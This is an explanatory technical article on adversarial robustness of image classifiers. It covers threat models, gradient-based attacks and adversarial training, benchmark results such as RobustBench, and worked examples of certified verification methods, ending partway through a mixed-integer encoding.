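# Certified and empirical robustness guarantees for neural networks, and whether certification extends to fairness

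## What it means for a classifier to be robust

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers usually test it on image classifiers. A neural network can label ordinary photographs accurately and still mislabel almost all of them after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. An empirical defence against them has survived the attacks that researchers tried on it, while a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Researchers have since tried to prove fairness in the same way, for instance by showing that a network scoring loan applications would not give any applicant a different answer because she is a woman.

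The problem has gone unsolved for more than ten years. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one undefended network labelled 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker could adjust each image slightly.

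### Scores, margins and a panda

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns one score for each class. For a CIFAR-10 image the list has 3,072 entries, because the picture has 32 × 32 pixels and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For robustness, what matters is how far ahead the right class is. If y is the true class, the margin over another class j, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

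$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x),$$

and the classifier is right when every one of these margins is positive. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.4 for "dog" and less for everything else. The smallest margin is 0.7, so an attacker has to shift the difference between two scores by only a little more than 0.7.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that a change too small for a person to see can alter a classifier's output. They moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, choosing each direction to increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier for the ImageNet collection. That step corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon, according to the picture's caption in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

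Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples mostly with arithmetic. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum will raise the score by ε × m × n. A standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so with an average weight size of 0.01, changing each entry by only 0.007 can move the score by about 10.5. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for small changes to add up in the same way. The cause is still in dispute. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to geometry instead. In their undefended network, the images confidently assigned to any one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, so every picture lies close to images that the network would assign to each of the other classes.

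### What the attacker may change

A change to an input is slight if it is small in some chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All inputs within a distance ε of x form a ball of radius ε around x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, set the radii for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

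The radius is written as 8/255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software then divides by 255. The attacker can move each value by up to eight steps, so a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values this way at once.

Neither of these two balls contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker who stays within that ℓ2 limit can change a single colour value by half the scale, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A guarantee in one norm at these radii therefore does not imply one in the other.

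The norm and radius are part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any mistake or one particular mistake. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the reverse. The ball defined by the norm and radius describes the adversary's capabilities. The usual assumption about knowledge is "white-box" access, meaning that the attacker knows all the network's parameters and how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where a design that depends on its own secrecy is considered weak.

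Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The radius has to be small for the same reason. Croce and colleagues rely on radii at which the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball, since otherwise a constant prediction would be wrong for some inputs in it.

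By the same rule, a defence should be judged only against attacks covered by its robustness claim. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's output from a red traffic light to a green one. That failure could be serious for a car, but it would not refute a claim of ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255, because recolouring a pixel this way would normally change its values by much more than 8/255.

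### One input or all of them

With the ball in place, robustness becomes a "for all" statement. A classifier is locally robust at an input x with true class y if

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x') = y.$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) expresses robustness in terms of margins, where the smallest margin anywhere in the ball must be greater than zero.

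Nobody can check this by testing every image in the ball. At 8/255, each colour value has 17 possible settings (fewer near the ends of the scale), which makes roughly 10^3780 images around a single CIFAR-10 picture. Random sampling does not help much. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Attackers therefore search deliberately for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone who wants a guarantee has to reason about the whole ball at once.

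Some definitions, such as the one in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), require only that the prediction stay the same throughout the ball, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image meets this requirement at any radius. Ignoring correctness hardly matters on a labelled test set, because one can count only the images that the classifier gets right, but it matters in deployment, where there are no labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class and does not show whether the current class is right.

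Local robustness describes how a classifier behaves around a single input. No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. Somewhere on the straight line between an image the network labels "cat" and one it labels "dog", the label changes, and images on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together but have different labels. Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an output, ⊥, for when the classifier abstains. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. The classifier therefore abstains in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes.

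A classifier can meet this definition by answering only where a proof shows that its prediction is stable within ε/2, and abstaining everywhere else. If it answers on two inputs no more than ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so both inputs must have the midpoint's class, and therefore the same class. A classifier that always abstains also meets the definition, so the definition is useful only together with a measure of how often the classifier answers correctly.

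Checking an existing network for global robustness is much harder than checking local robustness around one image. Global robustness has no fixed reference input and compares two runs of the network, so *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a "relational" property. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) checked local robustness on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For a version of global robustness that depends on the classifier's confidence, the earlier state of the art handled 15 such units, and the method in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) handles networks 500 units wide.

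### Three accuracies in order

Fix one classifier, one threat model and one set of test images. Call an image robust if the classifier labels it correctly everywhere in the ball. A valid proof can cover only robust images, so the certified images are a subset of the robust ones. No attack can succeed on a robust image, so the robust images are a subset of those that survive any given attack. Dividing by the number of test images gives

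$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same inequality, but confusingly calls the certified share on the left "empirical robust accuracy". The inequality holds only when the classifier, the threat model and the images are the same throughout, so one defence's certified accuracy can exceed another's empirical robust accuracy.

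Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images. A proof shows that 40 are safe, an attack breaks 45, and neither the proof nor the attack succeeds on the other 15. Certified accuracy is 40%, and empirical robust accuracy is 55%, the share of images that survived the attack. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 55%. The 45 broken images include any that the classifier got wrong without modification, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. If there were 10 of those, clean accuracy would be 90%. A better attack or proof would resolve some of the 15 and narrow the range, but it wouldn't make the classifier more robust.

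Tjeng and colleagues reported all three numbers for a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong standard attack left 60.78% of the digits correctly classified, while the best earlier proof method certified 37.51% as robust. Their own program determined whether each digit was robust and found the true figure to be 51.02%, almost ten percentage points below the attack's estimate and more than thirteen above the certified figure.

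The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy depends heavily on how it was trained. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and at 8/255 it kept 41.99% accuracy against a standard set of four attacks. Their proof program could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they put certified accuracy at about zero. They trained another network to be easier to certify. It had 36.69% accuracy under attack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The first network is probably more robust, since it scored higher under attack, but nobody has shown this.

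### What can go wrong with a proof, and what can refute it

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, an input and a radius, and tries to determine whether the network is robust within that radius of the input. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), the verifier either proves robustness, finds a counterexample, or returns an inconclusive result.

The inconclusive cases arise because the exact worst-case margin, the smallest margin anywhere in the ball, is NP-hard to compute, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Finding upper and lower bounds on the margin takes less computation. An attack that finds an input with a margin of −0.1 shows that the worst case is −0.1 or lower, so the image is not robust. A proof gives a lower bound, and if that bound is positive, the image is robust. But if the worst-case margin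 is 0.3 and a rough calculation only guarantees that it is above −0.2, the image is robust and the verifier cannot establish it. The method in *E-Globe* (2026) tightens both bounds and stops as soon as the upper bound falls below zero or the lower bound rises above it.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It can use rough bounds and still be sound, as long as the bounds err on the safe side. In Maleki and colleagues' terms, a sound verifier has no false positives but may have many false negatives, which are robust images that it fails to certify. Soundness is the only property of the verifier that the left half of the inequality depends on.

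A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether an input has an adversarial example within a given radius. The verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built is complete, but they stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image, which left some cases unresolved. On one MNIST network with a radius of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the digits and could not rule them out for another 16.45%. On a different network at the same radius, it resolved every digit and found adversarial examples for 4.38%.

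Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a certificate is much easier to refute than a reported robust accuracy. A certificate for an image is a claim about every input in the ball, so a single counterexample inside the ball refutes it. (Certificates from random noise have a small stated probability of error, so they can have rare counterexamples without being wrong.) An empirical robust accuracy of 55% already includes 45 failures in 100, so one more adversarial example doesn't contradict it. If a stronger attack breaks 6 of the 15 undecided images, the figure drops to 49%. The 55% is still a correct report of what the old attack did, but it was a poor estimate of the true robust accuracy. If the new attack broke one of the 40 images with a proof while staying within the threat model, the proof or the program that produced it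 would have to contain an error.

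## What surviving known attacks shows

The empirical defences that have held up best are versions of adversarial training, in which a program generates adversarial examples against the network throughout training and the network learns the right answers for them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the idea in 2014 in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". The method's value depends on the quality of the attacks, because researchers use one attack to generate the training data and another to measure the robust accuracy they report.

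### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the attacker's change, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the change within the ball that raises the loss most. The outer problem, training, is to find parameters that keep this worst loss low on average over the data.

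The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. If the loss is below 0.69, that probability is above one half, so the network classifies the image correctly. So if the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, no attack within the ball can succeed on it. In this sense, Mądry and colleagues could describe a small adversarial loss as a guarantee.

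To look for the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each colour value, its sign shows whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest end of the range. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

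In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The red value of 100 from earlier can then range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and more red raises the loss, the first three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the picture then reverse the slope, the next step takes it back to 106. The attack on the panda was a single step of this kind, with α equal to the whole radius.

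Training then adjusts the parameters on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

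### A lower bound on the worst case

PGD stops at a local maximum, a point from which small steps no longer help. A higher point may exist elsewhere in the ball, so all one can say is that

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose PGD finds a loss of 0.4 while the true maximum is 3.0. Training can bring the 0.4 down to 0.1 and leave the 3.0 where it was. (Certified training minimises an upper bound instead, so a low value there does settle the matter.)

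A network can withstand a weak attack without being robust to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples from a single-step attack at a large radius, the networks learned to classify those examples correctly but had no robustness to PGD. They argued that such false robustness is much less likely with PGD. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found many separate local maxima with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to every attack that relies on gradients, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

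A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. One CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, but only 56.1% after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% after twenty.

All 100,000 restarts followed the gradient, so if a defence makes the gradient useless, they can all fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful.

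### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the threat model set out in each defence's own paper. Their attacks reduced four of the seven to 0% accuracy.

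They found three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradients, and a way around each:

- Some defences include an operation with no usable slope, such as a clean-up step that rounds pixel values. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the clean-up step returned its input unchanged. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
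- Others add randomness, so that the gradient differs on every run. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Others pass the image through a long loop of computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

A defence can survive gradient-based attacks by accidentally disrupting the gradients they use. In one case, the network's scores passed through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. Removing the two operations broke the defence.

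Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs: an attacker who sees only the network's outputs does better than one who sees everything, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Any of these probably means that the attack is at fault. Their absence proves less, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) takes its title from that objection.

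Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. The defence papers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

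One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, obfuscates gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are largest and makes the loss jump, so the gradient describes the loss only in a very small region around the input. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that adding k-winners-take-all had made adversarial training worse.

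Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen does not give a failure rate for published defences in general. But they chose them before knowing the results, and every paper had passed peer review. The result therefore shows that a defence paper's own adaptive evaluation was weak evidence of robustness in 2020.

### A standard attack and a public table

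Careful attacks of this kind take an expert's time for every new defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

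The two versions of PGD maximise different losses because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when scores are far apart. If the cat picture from earlier scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.4 for "dog" and 2.0 for the next class, multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no prediction but reduces the probability of "dog" to about e⁻⁷⁰⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein's alternative divides the margin by the gap between the first and third scores, which gives 0.7/2.1, or one third, at any scale. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under the full set of four attacks.

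Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, where the two figures were within 0.03 points. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks and thirty for eight. AutoAttack was an obvious common standard because it needed no adjustment and took about as much computation as the papers' own tests. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

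The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its main ranking. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and Croce and colleagues partly accept this in the leaderboard's rules. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because a fixed test is unreliable on them. They also attach a warning to an entry when Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

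In April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm included these entries:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (ranked first) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another adversarially trained network with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
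| Network with a neural ODE block | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it seemed to improve the leading network by about 1.6 points. PGD with BPDA, the technique from 2018, then brought the combination down to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. The other MeanSparse entry also fell, from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of its underlying network. The neural ODE entry also scored below the network it was built on after an attacker transferred adversarial examples made for that simpler network. In all three cases the addition had mostly made the standard attack less effective.

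The k-winners-take-all entry is a different network from the one that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack with thirty random restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. This case led Croce and colleagues to add the warning.

AutoAttack may overstate the robustness of other entries too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the testing literature, reports that a newer attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It also cites 2025 work in which TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masked gradients under some settings. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES for the leading entry. That alone is no reason to think its 73.71% figure is wrong, but the figure is still only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy.

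The rise from 44.04% to 73.71% took a great deal of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network on 300 million synthetic images. Curves they fitted to the results of smaller runs predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that even with unlimited data, reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

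In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%. In the remaining tenth, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted, as with one labelled "horse" that no longer looked like a horse. The leaderboard's scoring is based on the assumption that changes of up to 8/255 leave the true label the same. Because this is not always so, some of the failures it counts are reasonable answers to altered pictures.

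### Planting weak points on purpose

Robust accuracy is an average, so two networks with the same robust accuracy may have very different weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller proposed looking for weak inputs by planting them in the training data, and they call the planted examples canaries.

They first trained a reference network on CIFAR-10 and used it to score every training image by

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1,$$

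where m is the margin of the true class over the best-scoring wrong class. The second term is the most that an attacker could take off the margin if the network behaved like a weighted sum near x, so a low score marks an image that is probably easy to attack. They took the lowest-scoring 1%, which is 500 of the 50,000 training images, and gave each the label of its best-scoring wrong class. A picture of a cat might now carry the label "dog". Then they trained a new network by Mądry and colleagues' method on the altered data.

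The network learned the false label for 337 of the canaries (67.40%). Jung and Szyller used PGD on each of these to look for a change within 8/255 that would restore the original label, and succeeded for 307 (91.10%). The usual attack succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the same network classified correctly.

The 91% and 37% figures measure different things, so the first is not the true failure rate behind the second. An ordinary attack makes the network misclassify a picture it had right, while a recovery makes it correctly classify a picture it had learned to get wrong. The training set still contains thousands of correctly labelled cats, so the false label probably holds only in a small region around the canary, and a small change to the picture would be enough to leave that region. An attacker would gain nothing by making that change. The way the canaries were selected also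 meant that they were fragile before anyone changed their labels.

An experiment with TRADES gives a rough idea of how much each factor matters. With randomly chosen images and false labels, the attack recovered 52.27% of the learned canaries, compared with 38.78% success on ordinary images. With fragile images and their best-scoring wrong labels, it recovered 64.29%, compared with 38.65%. So about half of the gap appears without selecting for fragility. The split is approximate because the network learned 17.60% of the random canaries and 98.00% of the fragile ones, and the recovery rate covers only those it learned. A cleaner comparison would attack equally fragile images with their true labels.

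The audit does give evidence that an average can hide large differences between inputs. PGD needed a change of only 4/255, half the usual radius, to recover 61.13% of the learned canaries in the network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The usual figure, robust accuracy on ordinary test images, did not reveal this problem. It was 51.31% for that network, slightly higher than the 49.43% for a network trained without canaries.

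Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on two certified defences and recovered no canary within its certified radius. The canaries also had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, so the weakness was visible in each image's certificate.

### Where attacks are the best evidence available

A robustness figure based on attacks is most believable when many different attacks produce about the same result. Mądry and colleagues' network is the best example. Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018 and could not refute its claimed robustness. AutoAttack lowered its reported accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%, and by April 2026 the leaderboard listed nothing lower. Croce and colleagues noted that the two strongest attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points. Such agreement can still mislead, since attacks often share a weakness. On an MNIST network whose robustness Tjeng and colleagues determined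 exactly, a strong attack had overstated robustness by almost ten points. But after years of attempts to break Mądry and colleagues' network, a collapse like that of k-winners-take-all looks unlikely.

Protection against one threat model is weak evidence of protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still empirically robust, but says that it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models. Testing is much easier to scale than training because an attack only has to run the network, with or without gradients. Researchers can therefore test networks far too large for today's exact proofs, without retraining or simplifying them.

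Empirical tests can also cover threats that nobody knows how to define. A proof needs a precise set of inputs, and no formula describes all the pictures in which a person would still see a red fox. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with no limit on how much a picture could be changed. The test pictures included some overlaid with geometric patterns, some with added objects, artistic renderings, and pictures with common kinds of image damage. To check that the patterned pictures were still recognizable, the researchers showed some to six people, who named the right object more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.

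The most robust model, the largest version of Meta's DINOv2, still failed on an average of 10.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the attacks' success rate. Models that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on patterned images coped with new pattern shapes but not with new colours. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness only to the kinds of change that someone tested. A failure is more conclusive, because anyone can check the model's label against the picture.

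## Proofs that cover every input in a region

A deterministic verifier calculates with whole sets of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. The approach comes from software engineering, where programmers prove that code does the right thing for every permitted input. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) explains that it carries over to neural networks because an ordinary network is a program without loops that multiplies, adds, and replaces negative numbers with zero.

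### A network small enough to check by hand

The main techniques all show up in a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, adapted from an example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2.$$

Let h₁ be the score for "cat" and h₂ the score for "dog", so that m = h₁ − h₂ is the margin of "cat" over "dog". At the input (0.5, 0.2), which is a cat, h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0.3, so the margin is 0.4 and the network classifies it correctly. The attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to ε.

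Start with ε = 0.12. Then x₁ lies between 0.38 and 0.62, and x₂ between 0.08 and 0.32. The simplest calculation carries these ranges forward. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46, so h₁ is at least 0.46. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54, so h₂ is at most 0.54. Subtracting gives

$$m \ge 0.46 - 0.54 = -0.08.$$

The bound is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also too low, because it combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.38, with the highest value of h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.62, and no single input has both.

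Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping each unit as a formula in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. Within this ball, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both always positive (the difference is at least 0.38 − 0.32 = 0.06), so neither ReLU changes anything. The margin is therefore

$$m = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 \ge 2 \times 0.08 = 0.16.$$

The x₁ terms cancel, and 0.16 is the exact minimum. The network is robust at ε = 0.12.

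At ε = 0.19 the ranges are 0.31 to 0.69 for x₁ and 0.01 to 0.39 for x₂. The sum is still always positive, but the difference now runs from −0.08 to 0.68. For some inputs in the ball h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, and for others it is zero. Researchers call such a unit unstable. No single linear formula describes it, so the verifier uses a straight line that never falls below it. The best such line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range, from 0 at −0.08 to 0.68 at 0.68:

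$$h_2 \le \frac{0.68}{0.76}\,(x_1 - x_2 + 0.08).$$

Putting this into the margin gives

$$m \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{0.68}{0.76}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.08) \approx 0.105\,x_1 + 1.895\,x_2 - 0.072.$$

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at the lowest input values, x₁ = 0.31 and x₂ = 0.01, where the bound is −0.02. The proof narrowly fails again. At that point h₁ is 0.32 and the true h₂ is 0.30, so the network classifies this input correctly by a margin of 0.02. The proof fails only because the line lies above the ReLU and gives h₂ as 0.34.

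Splitting the problem into two cases closes the gap. If h₂ is active, so that x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ as before, which is at least 0.02. If h₂ is inactive, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.32. Every input in the ball falls under one of these cases, so m ≥ 0.02 throughout the ball and the network is robust at ε = 0.19.

At ε = 0.25 no proof exists, because the attacker can now choose (0.5, −0.05). At that input, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.55, so the margin is −0.1 and the network outputs "dog".

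With a network this small, we can calculate how large an ε each technique can certify. The interval bound is 0.4 − 4ε, which is positive only below ε = 0.10. The linear bound is exact, at 0.4 − 2ε, until h₂ becomes unstable at ε = 0.15. Beyond that it becomes 0.55 − 3ε, which stays positive up to about ε = 0.183. The network is robust for every ε below 0.20, but only the split certifies that whole range.

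### The same calculations in larger networks

Interval bound propagation applies the first calculation layer by layer. If a unit computes a weighted sum of inputs that lie between lᵢ and uᵢ, the sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower end and every input with a negative weight is at its upper end:

$$\underline{z} = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i + b.$$

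The upper bound uses the opposite end of each input's interval, and a ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But it ignores how the inputs to each layer depend on one another, as happened above with x₁, and the error compounds with depth. Interval bounds are therefore of little use on an ordinary deep network, although researchers can train networks on which they work well.

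Zonotopes keep some of the lost information. The verifiers CORA and PyRAT use them to represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.12, the inputs above become x₁ = 0.5 + 0.12e₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.12e₂. When the verifier subtracts h₂ from h₁, the e₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.4 + 0.24e₂, which is at least 0.16.

CROWN, a method from 2018, generalises the linear bounds. For an unstable unit whose input z lies between l and u, it uses

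$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The calculation runs backwards from the margin. The verifier replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with one of its two lines, taking the lower line where a larger value would help the right class and the upper line where it would hurt. That leaves a weighted sum of units one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the step until it has a weighted sum of the inputs, a·x + c. The smallest value of that sum over the ball around an input x₀ is

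$$a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_1,$$

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. In the example at ε = 0.19, this comes to 0.36 − 0.19 × 2 = −0.02.

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good values by gradient ascent. If the search stops too early, the bound is looser than it could be but still valid. An attack is a similar search, but stopping it too early makes the network look safer than it is.

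Exact encodings do without approximation. Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable unit with a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. For h₂ at ε = 0.19, with z standing for x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge z, \quad h_2 \le 0.68\,\delta, \quad h_2 \le z + 0.08\,(1 - \delta).$$

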